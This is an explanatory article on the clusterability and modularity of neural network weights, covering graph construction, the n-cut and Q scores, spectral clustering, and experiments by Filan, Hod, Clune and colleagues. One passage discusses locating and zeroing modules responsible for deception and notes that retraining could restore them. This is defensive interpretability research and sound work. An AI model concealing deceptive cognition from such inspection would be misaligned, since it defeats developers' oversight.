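# Modularity and clusterability of neural network weights

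## The question and why it is asked

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Clusterability is how well those neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. It is one measurable aspect of modularity, the degree to which a system consists of parts that work largely independently. Researchers measure clusterability to learn whether ordinary training produces such groups to a greater degree than chance would. They also want to know whether each group does a job of its own, since most of the practical value of finding such groups depends on that. The interest comes mainly from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

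### Neurons, weights and training

The neurons in an artificial neural network are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, which gradually lower the network's error on a set of examples.

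A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), has a weight between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the next. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained MLPs with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each on 28-by-28-pixel images in ten classes. Such a network has about 400,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards but far more than a person could read one at a time.

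A convolutional network (CNN) processes images with small filters. Each filter slides across the image and responds to one pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. The map of its responses is called a channel. Later layers apply their own filters to the channels of earlier layers. In work on clusterability, each channel counts as one neuron.

The experiments repeatedly add pruning, dropout, and L1 or L2 regularization to ordinary training because these change how weight is distributed over the connections. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero during or after training. Filan and colleagues pruned their MLPs until 90 percent of the weights were zero. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, which keeps the network from relying on any small group of them. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights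 towards zero. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of their squares, so it penalizes large weights disproportionately.

### Wiring and function

Structural modularity is a property of a network's wiring, so a researcher can judge it from the weights alone. Functional modularity concerns what the parts do, and judging it requires running the network, either to record activations or to see which abilities disappear when chosen neurons are turned off. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) makes the functional idea more precise by defining local specialization as the degree to which distinct groups of neurons carry out distinct sub-tasks that a person can understand.

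Neuroscientists have mapped language, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular brain regions, and an artificial network might plausibly have functional regions too. Finding clusters in its weights is not enough to show this, because a strong connection shows only that one neuron influences another, not what the two compute. A tight cluster could perform two unrelated tasks, or half of one. Filan and colleagues also point out that any unevenness in the weights can produce some clustering.

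The reverse inference is no safer, because neurons that jointly perform one task could be scattered across a network and only weakly connected to each other. There is also more than one way to define what a neuron does. Two neurons may count as similar because the same inputs activate them or because they affect the output in the same way, and these two criteria can produce different groups.

Networks trained to be modular give a more direct reason for caution. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a penalty, added during training, that discourages clusters from interfering with one another. The penalty separated the clusters, but automated interpretability methods found no obvious specialization in them. The separation was still somewhat useful because it reduced the effective size of circuits, the sets of neurons and connections that produce a particular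 behaviour, and so left less of the network to search.

### What modular networks would offer

Modularity would make a neural network easier to understand. If one part of a network barely affects another, an analyst can study each alone and then combine the findings into an account of the whole. Without such parts, an explanation of any one neuron may depend on every other neuron.

Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), connects this hope to a choice about how to view a network. Interpretability research has mostly treated networks as collections of features that people can recognize, such as a curve or a wheel. A less explored option is to treat a network as a computer program with several steps. This seems to require that the network's parts be independent enough to understand in isolation, and that each part implement a recognizable subroutine.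 The wiring gives evidence about whether the parts are independent, but doesn't settle whether they implement recognizable subroutines.

Some evidence suggests that such subroutines exist. Hod and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers studied an image network by hand and traced its car detector to neurons that detect parts of cars. This work is slow, so a method that automatically proposed promising groups of neurons would save much of the labour, even if many of its proposals were worthless.

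Modularity might also help make advanced AI systems safer. If structural modules do implement functional ones, developers could look for the modules responsible for kinds of cognition they want a system to avoid, such as deception, and set the weights in them to zero. Locating a module is a more modest aim than reading specific thoughts out of a network, and fairly crude monitoring of activations might be enough. Removing a module would also damage useful abilities, so the developers would train the network further and hope that those abilities return without the unwanted module. This would help most where a system acquires much of its ability in a long first phase of training on material that is hard to control, such as text from the internet. A language model learns to reproduce the offensive content in that text along with everything else. In a more speculative version of the plan, developers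 deliberately train a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour collects in a module they can then remove.

All of this assumes that neurons grouped by their connections also share a function. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that different functions can share neurons. Removing a module might then remove abilities that nobody meant to touch, or leave behind some unwanted behaviour that depends on neurons outside it. Retraining could also bring the module back, through the same pressures that first produced it.

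### A cost on connections

One reason to expect modules in trained networks comes from biology. An organism has to build and maintain its connections, spend energy on signals and tolerate delays. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether selection to reduce these burdens would produce modular networks even without selection for modularity itself.

They did so with simulated evolution. Each network received eight inputs, representing the pixels of a small retina, and had to detect whether a pattern of interest appeared on both the left half and the right half. The task divides naturally into parts because a network can classify each half separately and then combine the results. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less wiring,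 measured by the summed squared length of their connections, although this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

The researchers scored the results with Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected in a random network with equally many connections. The median Q was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without one. When they split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q, the left and right inputs landed in different groups in 56 percent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better. In the median run, the final network gave 100 percent correct answers, compared with 98 percent under selection for performance alone. They also adapted faster. When the task changed to detecting a pattern on *either* side, they needed a median of 3 generations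 to master it, compared with 65 for the others.

Penalizing the number of connections had much the same effect as penalizing their length. The result also did not come merely from having two goals, because a second goal made of random numbers did not raise modularity in the same way.

Two other findings make it harder to infer a network's function from its wiring. Clune and colleagues also tested a task with no natural parts. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on, so it needed information from the whole retina. The connection cost raised modularity there as well, though not as much. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs also tended to be more modular, regardless of performance. Sparse networks can therefore be modular even when the task has no separate parts.

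Another candidate explanation is that modules evolve in environments where the overall problems change quickly but the sub-problems stay the same. This was the leading hypothesis when the connection-cost experiment appeared. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, a 2015 follow-up, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network. Clune and colleagues found that changing environments and a connection cost together produced more modularity than either alone.

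These simulations differ greatly from modern networks. The retina networks had at most 14 hidden neurons, and they changed by random mutation, whereas ordinary training makes calculated adjustments. A fully connected layer in software also has no distances, so it has no long connections to penalize. The nearest equivalent to such a penalty is pruning, which limits how many connections survive. The analogy is imperfect, since pruning typically starts when training is nearly complete and the evolutionary pressure acted from the beginning, but it shaped the first large set of measurements.

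### The Berkeley preprint and its titles

Those measurements came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2020 a group there released a preprint, "Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular". Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) gave a later version a narrower title, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. They trained small MLPs on simple image datasets, pruned them, and compared each with 320 shuffles, which are copies with the weights randomly rearranged within each layer. They gave the biological hypothesis about connection costs as their reason for pruning.

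By adding the word, the group conceded that its main evidence was about pruned networks and did not support a claim about neural networks in general. Even for pruned networks, the evidence was mixed. Without dropout, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, only one of the ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. Unpruned networks can also be clusterable. In the preprint's appendix, ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were all more clusterable than their shuffles before any pruning.

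"Surprisingly modular" was also a generous description because the trained networks were, in the preprint's words, "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The group scored its divisions with n-cut, which adds up, over the clusters, the share of each cluster's connection weight that leaves it. With four clusters, the pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout averaged an n-cut of about 2, so half of an average cluster's connection weight led outside it. In untrained networks, the figure was close to 60 percent.

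The paper also warns that people might mistake a technique that gives limited insight into a network for one that gives a great deal, and so feel falsely assured that a system is safe. This warning is relevant to the plan to find and remove dangerous modules. The paper adds that its own work gave almost no understanding of what the modules did.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* superseded the preprint in 2021, and CHAI (2021) announced it that April. The new paper extended the measurements to much larger image networks and found that trained networks are often, though not always, more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled. The preprint had used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, while the new paper treats clusterability as a graph-theoretic analogue of modularity. This change matters because clusterability describes only how a network is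 wired, and function has to be tested separately.

To measure clusterability, researchers first turn the network into a graph and choose a way to score any division of it into groups. There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so they search for a good one. Its score means little without a comparison to random networks, and the choice of those networks determines what counts as "more than chance". Researchers can then interpret the measurements, look for what in training produced the clusters, and test whether the groups have distinct functions. They can also ask whether it is possible to train networks to have clearer groups, and whether single neurons were the right things to group.

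## Turning a network into a graph and scoring a division

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge can have a weight for the strength of the link. Some seemingly minor choices in building such a graph from a neural network and scoring its divisions can change the score, or even the clusters, when the network's behaviour stays the same.

### Nodes and edges

Filan and colleagues turn an MLP into a graph by making every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the ten output scores. Only neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. Their MLPs with four hidden layers become graphs with 1,818 nodes. Pruning sometimes removes all of a neuron's connections, and the graph omits such neurons because they no longer do anything in the network.

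In a CNN, each channel is a node. One channel feeds another through a slice of the filter, which is a small grid of numbers (nine for a three-by-three filter). Filan and colleagues use the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) as the edge weight. They found essentially similar results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so a CNN's score describes only its convolutional part.

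Many CNNs also use batch normalization between layers, which standardizes the spread of each channel's values and then multiplies them by a learned factor. The standardization cancels the size of the raw weights, so they are a poor measure of how strongly one channel influences another. Hod and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is the learned factor, σ is a running estimate of the channel's standard deviation and ε is a small constant. In networks with skip connections, where a channel can feed several later layers directly, they count that channel as a separate neuron for each of those layers.

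### What the graph leaves out

The graph discards the sign of each weight. A weight of −0.9 suppresses the next neuron and a weight of 0.9 excites it, but both give the same edge. This is acceptable for judging whether two neurons are independent, since the second depends heavily on the first either way, but it matters more for understanding what a cluster computes. Summing a filter slice also discards its pattern, so a slice that detects edges and one that blurs the image can have the same weight in the graph.

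The graph also leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. A large negative bias can keep a neuron at zero for nearly every image, so its strong connections have almost no effect, but they still count in full. The graph leaves out the data as well. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the weights attached to them don't affect how the network distinguishes digits, but the graph includes them like any others.

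Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activations. They ran each network on a validation set and weighted the edge between two neurons by the squared Spearman correlation of their activations. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it measures how consistently one neuron's activation rises or falls with another's, even if the relation is not linear. Squaring removes the sign here as well. They used the values before the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because how far a neuron is below zero may indicate how clearly some feature is absent. They built both kinds of graph in two versions, one for the whole network and one for each layer together with its neighbours.

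Correlation graphs are much denser than weight graphs, because any two neurons can correlate, including neurons many layers apart. Two neurons that both respond to stripes will correlate strongly even if no connection joins them. A good division of a correlation graph is therefore evidence of similar activity, but it doesn't show that the wiring is modular. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* describes another kind of edge, based on how similarly training adjusts the weights, on the theory that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit.

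### The normalized cut

Write wᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, with wᵢⱼ = 0 if they have no edge. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The volume of a cluster X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the cluster counts twice in the volume, once for each end, and an edge that leaves the cluster counts once. Let cut(X) be the total weight of the edges that leave X. The n-cut of a partition into k clusters is then

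n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

It is 0 if no edge crosses between clusters and k if every edge does.

Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut as a probability. If we cut every edge in the middle, each of its two neurons keeps a stub with the edge's full weight. We then pick one of the k clusters at random, and one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The stubs in cluster X have total weight vol(X), and those whose edges leave the cluster have total weight cut(X), so the chance of picking a stub whose edge leaves X is cut(X)/vol(X). Averaging this chance over the k clusters gives the n-cut divided by k.

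If the neurons are sorted at random into k clusters of equal size, the far end of a stub is equally likely to be in any cluster. It is therefore outside the stub's own cluster with probability (k − 1)/k, and the n-cut is about k − 1. Most of Filan and colleagues' experiments used 12 clusters, for which a random division would score about 11. Their untrained MLPs scored slightly better, between 10.2 and 10.4, because a search for the best division can exploit small irregularities even in random weights.

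Scores for different numbers of clusters are not directly comparable. With ten clusters instead of four, the average n-cut of the pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout rises from about 2 to 7.1. The share of weight that leaves an average cluster rises from about 50 to 71 percent, but the share for a random division would also rise, from 75 to 90 percent.

### A worked example

A network of six neurons is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two middle neurons and two outputs, arranged in a top track and a bottom track. Every weight within a track is 0.9, and every weight between tracks is 0.1.

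Each input and each output has a degree of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Each middle neuron has edges on both sides, so its degree is 2. Each track therefore has a volume of 4. Four edges of weight 0.1 run between the tracks, which makes the cut 0.4. A tenth of each track's weight leaves it, so the division into two tracks scores 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2. No other division into two clusters scores as low.

Rearranging the four weights between the inputs and the middle neurons, so that the top input has both 0.9s and the bottom input has both 0.1s, raises the volume of the top track to 4.8 and lowers that of the bottom track to 3.2. The cut grows to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The two-track partition now scores 1.2/4.8 + 1.2/3.2 = 0.625, and no other partition scores lower. The layer contains the same numbers as before, so the change in score comes entirely from their arrangement, which is the fact that comparing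 a network with its shuffles relies on.

A single shuffle can be misleading, though. This layer's two 0.9s and two 0.1s can be arranged in six ways. The best partition scores 0.2 in two of them (the original and a version in which the tracks cross over), about 0.25 in another two, and 0.625 in the other two.

The rearranged network also shows why the n-cut divides by volume. As Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, a method that only minimizes the weight of the cut edges will put every node in one group, which cuts nothing. If the researcher forbids that, the best division is often a single node against all the rest. Here the bottom input's edges have a total weight of only 0.2, so splitting it off cuts far less than the 1.2 between the tracks. But its n-cut is 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/7.8, or about 1.03, where the first term is 1 because all of a lone neuron's edge weight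 leaves its cluster.

Dividing by volume does not rule out every unhelpful partition. A small group of neurons with strong connections to each other and almost none to the rest also gets a low score. Filan and colleagues occasionally found n-cuts near zero in networks trained with L2 regularization, apparently for this reason. They thought these low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained the networks until the score was well above zero. That is reasonable, but it means they discarded some networks because of their scores.

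The layer structure alone can also produce low scores. A network with five layers of two neurons, in which every weight is 0.5, has no tracks. Separating its first two layers from the last three cuts only the connections between layers two and three, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/10, or about 0.53. A random division would score about 1. Something similar probably happened when Filan and colleagues asked for only two clusters. Their pruned MLPs averaged between 0.31 and 0.33, and the shuffled networks scored almost the same. A cut between the first and second hidden layers would score about 0.34 if all the remaining weights were equal. A cluster can therefore be just a series of consecutive layers, and a low n-cut alone does not show that a network has parts working in parallel.

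### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so multiplying its input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the graph therefore changes, but the network still gives the same output for every input.

Suppose the middle neurons of the original two-track network use ReLUs, and the top one is rescaled in this way so that its incoming weights become 9 and 1 and its outgoing weights become 0.09 and 0.01. The cut is now 1.21, and the tracks have volumes of 19.39 and 4.81, so the n-cut of the two-track partition rises from 0.2 to about 0.31. The two tracks are also no longer the best division. Moving the top output into the bottom cluster lowers the n-cut to about 0.30, because this output now has a weight of 0.09 to its own track and 0.1 to the other.

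Rescaling can also make a network look more clusterable. Suppose we divide the incoming weights of both middle neurons in the rearranged network by 10 and multiply their outgoing weights by 10. The outgoing weights are now much larger than the incoming ones, and the n-cut of the two-track partition falls from 0.625 to about 0.21. The n-cut is therefore a property of one particular set of weights, although infinitely many other sets compute the same function.

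How much this distorts published measurements is unclear. Nothing in ordinary training directly favors scaling some neurons up and others down. But L2 regularization affects the scale, since its penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. Part of the regularization's effect on clusterability could therefore come from scale alone.

Filan and colleagues describe a correction, but only for the experiments in which they trained networks to be more clusterable. Otherwise, training could improve the score by rescaling neurons without making the network more modular. After each training step, they rescale every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias together have an L2 norm of √2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. They chose √2 to preserve the benefits of a common method for setting the starting weights. This procedure turns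 the original two-track network and its rescaled version into the same network, with an n-cut of 0.2.

For ordinarily trained MLPs, the graph uses the final weights without rescaling them. In CNNs, the batch-normalization factor accounts for the arbitrary size of the raw weights, but a larger γ can still offset smaller weights in the next layer. Correlation graphs are unaffected by such rescaling, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change their ranks.

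### Modularity Q

The score Q, which Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks, builds the comparison with chance into the formula. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, gives a version for graphs with weighted edges:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m], counting only pairs i, j in the same cluster

Here m is the total weight of all edges. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected weight between neurons i and j if the edges were random but every neuron kept its degree. A division no better than chance has a Q of zero, and the maximum is 1. According to Newman, a value of about 0.3 or more usually indicates a good division.

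When all k clusters have the same volume, Q = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k, so Q and the n-cut contain the same information. The pruned MNIST networks with an n-cut of about 2 for four clusters would then have a Q of about 0.25, slightly below the threshold in Newman's rule of thumb.

The n-cut and Q differ more in how researchers use them. With the n-cut, the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance and always gets that many. With Q, the search can determine the number and size of the clusters, and it can also find no good division. This makes Q attractive when nobody knows how many modules to expect. But Q's random baseline fits layered networks imperfectly, because it allows edges between neurons in the same layer, which these networks cannot have. In the five-layer network with equal weights, the split between early and late layers has a Q of about 0.22, even though the network has no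 tracks.

The formula for Q also works for weights other than 0 and 1. Newman shows that an edge of weight 3 can be treated as three parallel edges of weight 1, which leaves the formula unchanged, and smaller units extend the argument to fractions. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* is therefore mistaken in claiming that the formula assumes weights of 0 or 1, which is one of its reasons for not using Q.

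He also warns that weights are useful for finding groups only if a large weight means that two nodes are close or similar. This applies to the n-cut too. Air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, but the cities are neither close nor alike. The weights in a neural network measure influence, which resembles traffic more than similarity. Grouping neurons by weight is therefore better suited to finding parts that could work independently than to finding neurons that do similar things.

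Newman's formula requires non-negative weights. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) extends Q to negative ones. The extended score equals ordinary Q if there are no negative weights, and it changes sign if all the weights do. Negative edges inside a cluster therefore lower the score. This makes more sense in a social network, where a negative edge can stand for hostility, than in a neural network, where one neuron may suppress another as part of a single computation.

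### The share of squared weight inside clusters

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* introduces a simpler measure, C, for the weight matrix between two layers. Both the input neurons and the output neurons of the matrix belong to k clusters, and C is the share of squared weight that stays within them:

C = (Σ wᵢⱼ² for i and j in the same cluster) / (Σ wᵢⱼ² for all i and j)

C equals 1 if no weights connect different clusters. With k clusters of equal size, a random division scores about 1/k, and networks with ordinary training score little more than that. Because C squares the weights, a weight of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as a weight of 0.1, compared with nine times as much in the n-cut. C also takes little compute and changes smoothly with the weights, so it is convenient as a training target.

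The table gives the three scores for the two-track partition of the six-neuron network. Chance levels assume two clusters of equal size.

| Score | Chance level | Original weights | First matrix rearranged | Top middle neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut (lower is more clusterable) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| Q (higher is more clusterable) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| C of the first matrix (higher is more clusterable) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

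Rescaling leaves C unchanged in this example only because both middle neurons receive the same share of their incoming weight from within their own cluster. In the rearranged network, these shares differ, and multiplying the top middle neuron's incoming weights by 10 raises C from 0.5 to 0.98.

Another weakness is that the formula does not keep the clusters balanced. Putting every neuron in one cluster gives a perfect C of 1. In the rearranged matrix, grouping the top input with both middle neurons and leaving the bottom input alone gives 0.99. C is therefore hard to judge without knowing the cluster sizes. A high C in every layer also does not guarantee that one layer's clusters correspond to the next layer's, because each matrix is scored separately. According to the paper, modules several layers deep would require matching the clusters across matrices.

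### Groups of neurons with similar wiring

The n-cut, Q and C all give a division a better score when the edges inside its clusters are strong. Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so a method that looks for dense connections inside a group cannot find groups within a layer. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead groups neurons of the same layer if they connect to roughly the same neurons in the layers before and after.

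They first set each weight to 1 if its absolute value reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. They then fit a statistical model in which each group of neurons has its own probabilities of connecting to particular neurons in the adjacent layers. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating these probabilities from the current groups and reassigning each neuron to the group whose probabilities best fit its connections.

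Grouping neurons by shared wiring can give a completely different result from grouping them by independence. If every neuron in a layer connects strongly to every neuron in the adjacent layers, the layer's neurons all have the same wiring and form one group, although no part of the layer is independent of anything else. The two groupings agree when a network consists of separate tracks. Watanabe and colleagues tested this by merging data from three unrelated small networks and training a single network on it. Their method correctly divided that network into three. When they added links between the three sources, the method still worked almost perfectly with up to seven bundles of extra connections and began to fail at eight.

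They scored these groups by calculating Q on a new graph, in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the number of neighbours those neurons share. On the artificial data, networks with a higher Q usually made smaller errors on new examples. The correlation between Q and error was as strong as −0.61, but it varied with the settings, and one combination showed no relation. On real statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03. Modular wiring may therefore be associated with better performance only when the task has separate parts.

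A weakness of the method was that the simplified picture of how groups connect changed greatly with the threshold. In a follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) kept positive and negative connections in separate matrices, so that excitation and suppression were treated as different kinds of connection. They also measured what each group does. To find how much an input matters to a group, they replaced that input with its average over the training data and recorded how much the group's activations changed. To find how much the group matters to an output, they replaced the group's activations with their averages and recorded the change in the output. This approach still needs a threshold to form the groups, but not to describe their roles. As Filan and colleagues point out, this line of work did not compare trained networks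 with untrained or shuffled ones, so it doesn't show whether the groups are clearer than chance would produce.

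## Finding the best division with spectral clustering

An n-cut describes one partition, so measuring a network's clusterability means finding a partition with a low n-cut. There are too many partitions to try them all. The 1,818 neurons of Filan and colleagues' MLPs can be split into two clusters in 2¹⁸¹⁷ − 1 ways, a number with 547 digits, and into 12 clusters in far more. No known fast algorithm always finds the best partition, either. Minimizing the n-cut is NP-hard, so an algorithm that did would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

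Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, in a version that Shi and Malik published in 2000 for dividing images into regions. The method replaces the hard problem with an easier one, solves the easier one exactly, and converts the solution into a partition. This partition is often good, but it may not be the best one.

### The normalized Laplacian

Suppose we give every neuron i a number fᵢ and want strongly connected neurons to have similar numbers. The following sum measures how far we are from that:

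½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

Each edge adds its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The ½ corrects for the sum counting every edge twice. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) shows that this expression equals fᵀLf, where L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. W is the matrix of edge weights, and D is a matrix with the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

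The n-cut is a special case of this sum. If each neuron in a cluster X gets the number 1/√vol(X) and every other neuron gets 0, edges with both ends inside X or both ends outside it add nothing. An edge that leaves X adds its weight divided by vol(X), so the sum is cut(X)/vol(X), which is the cluster's term in the n-cut. Minimizing the n-cut therefore means choosing k lists of this form, one per cluster, so that their sums have the smallest total.

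The problem is hard because each list may contain only two values and every neuron must belong to exactly one cluster. Spectral clustering drops these requirements and allows any real numbers. It keeps two conditions that the cluster lists already satisfy: Σ dᵢfᵢ² = 1 for each list, and Σ dᵢfᵢgᵢ = 0 for any two lists f and g. The first prevents the method from making all the numbers tiny, and the second prevents it from using the same list k times.

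The k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L, with the smallest eigenvalues solve this relaxed problem exactly. An eigenvector u is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue λ. For this matrix, the weighted average of a neuron's neighbours' numbers equals 1 − λ times the neuron's own number. If λ is close to 0, the numbers change little along strong edges.

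The minimum of the relaxed problem is λ₁ + … + λₖ. Every partition into k clusters also satisfies the relaxed conditions, so none can have an n-cut below that sum.

### From eigenvectors to clusters

The eigenvectors rarely contain just two values, so the algorithm still has to turn them into clusters. Its full sequence is:

1. Compute the normalized Laplacian from the edge weights.
2. Find its first k eigenvectors, each of which has one number per neuron.
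3. Use each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points into k groups with k-means.
5. Put neurons in the same cluster if their points are in the same group, and calculate the n-cut.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. In Filan and colleagues' main experiments, k is 12, so each neuron becomes a point in 12 dimensions. The graph has to leave out neurons that pruning has disconnected, because their degree is zero and computing D⁻¹ would mean dividing by it.

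### The two-track network

The six-neuron network from the worked example has weights of 0.9 within its two tracks and 0.1 between them. Its normalized Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1.8 and 2. The first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, as it does in any graph, so it does not help separate them. The second gives every neuron in the top track 1 and every neuron in the bottom track −1.

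This is easy to check by hand. The top input has an edge of 0.9 to the top middle neuron and 0.1 to the bottom middle neuron, so the weighted average of its neighbours is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. This is (1 − 0.2) times its own number, 1, as it should be for an eigenvalue of 0.2. The other neurons give the same result, except that the average is −0.8 in the bottom track.

The six neurons therefore fall on two points, and k-means with k = 2 recovers the tracks. With two clusters, one can also skip k-means and round the second eigenvector directly, as *Fast communication-efficient spectral clustering over distributed data* (2019) does. No partition into two clusters can have an n-cut lower than the sum of the first two eigenvalues. Here that sum is 0.2, which equals the n-cut of the two-track partition, so this partition is optimal.

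### What low eigenvalues reveal

If a graph consists of k parts with no edges between them, exactly k of its eigenvalues are zero. Von Luxburg's proof uses the sum of squared differences, which is zero only when every edge joins two equal numbers. The numbers must then be constant within each part, but they can differ freely between parts. All the neurons in a part share the same point, and different parts have different points, so k-means can easily separate the parts. Weak edges between the parts raise the eigenvalues slightly above zero and spread the points out a little.

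The Cheeger inequality makes this precise for two groups. Let ρ(2) be the smallest share for which the graph has two non-overlapping groups that each send no more than that share of their weight outside. Then

λ₂/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2λ₂)

Two well-separated groups must exist if the second eigenvalue is small, and cannot exist if it is large. In the two-track network, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and each track sends a tenth of its weight outside. That share is exactly the lower limit, which is half the eigenvalue. The upper limit is much looser, at about 0.63.

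*Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan, 2011) extended the result to any number of groups. It proved that λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ O(k²)√λₖ, where O(k²) is at most k² times a fixed constant. A graph therefore has k well-separated groups if its kth eigenvalue is close enough to zero, and lacks them if that eigenvalue is large.

The guarantee is weak for neural networks. A share can never exceed 1, so the upper limit is informative only when it is below 1. With 12 clusters, this would require λ₁₂ to be below about 0.00005, even if the constant were 1. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) makes the same point about large k in general. Lee and colleagues also proved a version that replaces k² with √(log k), but it requires the 2kth eigenvalue (the 24th for 12 clusters) to be small.

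The proof is also for a slightly different algorithm, which divides the points randomly by position instead of using k-means. Lee and colleagues left open whether k-means has a similar guarantee. The theory therefore explains why spectral clustering is a sensible method, but it gives little information about how close a given n-cut of 8 or 9 is to the best possible.

### Choosing the number of clusters

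Users of spectral clustering often choose the number of clusters by looking for a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues. In the two-track network, the jump from 0.2 to 1 after the second eigenvalue suggests two clusters. A theorem by Lee and colleagues partly supports this practice. If the eigenvalues rise steeply enough between the 2kth and the 4kth, the upper limit on ρ(k) no longer grows with k.

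Filan and colleagues instead used 12 clusters for every network. Fixing the number keeps scores comparable, but the results could depend on the number chosen. To test this, they divided pruned MLPs into 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters, using ten networks per condition and 320 shuffles of each network. The table gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, then the average for their shuffles, and in brackets how many of the ten trained networks scored lower than all 320 of their shuffles.

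| Clusters | MNIST | MNIST, dropout | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333, 0.330 (0) | 0.332, 0.323 (0) | 0.319, 0.313 (0) | 0.312, 0.312 (0) |
| 4 | 2.000, 2.042 (7) | 1.840, 2.039 (10) | 1.880, 1.992 (10) | 1.726, 2.013 (10) |
| 7 | 4.556, 4.710 (10) | 4.222, 4.712 (10) | 4.351, 4.613 (10) | 4.079, 4.663 (10) |
| 10 | 7.137, 7.397 (10) | 6.688, 7.421 (10) | 6.975, 7.257 (9) | 6.460, 7.339 (10) |

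With four or more clusters, the exact number of clusters, k, makes little difference. Networks trained without dropout score 2 to 6 percent below their shuffles, and those trained with dropout score 10 to 14 percent below. The average accuracies are identical for all four values of k, which suggests that the researchers scored the same networks each time. If so, the similar results show that the finding is robust to k, but they are not three independent replications.

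With two clusters, no trained network beat all its shuffles, and on average the trained networks did as well as their shuffles or slightly worse. In response, Filan and colleagues conjectured that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons, but they did not explain why two is too few. The upper limit is unavoidable because with one neuron per cluster, every edge leaves its cluster and every network scores the same.

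The likely reason is the cut between early and late layers described in the previous section. Shuffling leaves the total weight between two layers unchanged, so this cut has the same n-cut in a network and in all its shuffles. If the search returns this cut, the comparison cannot detect any other structure.

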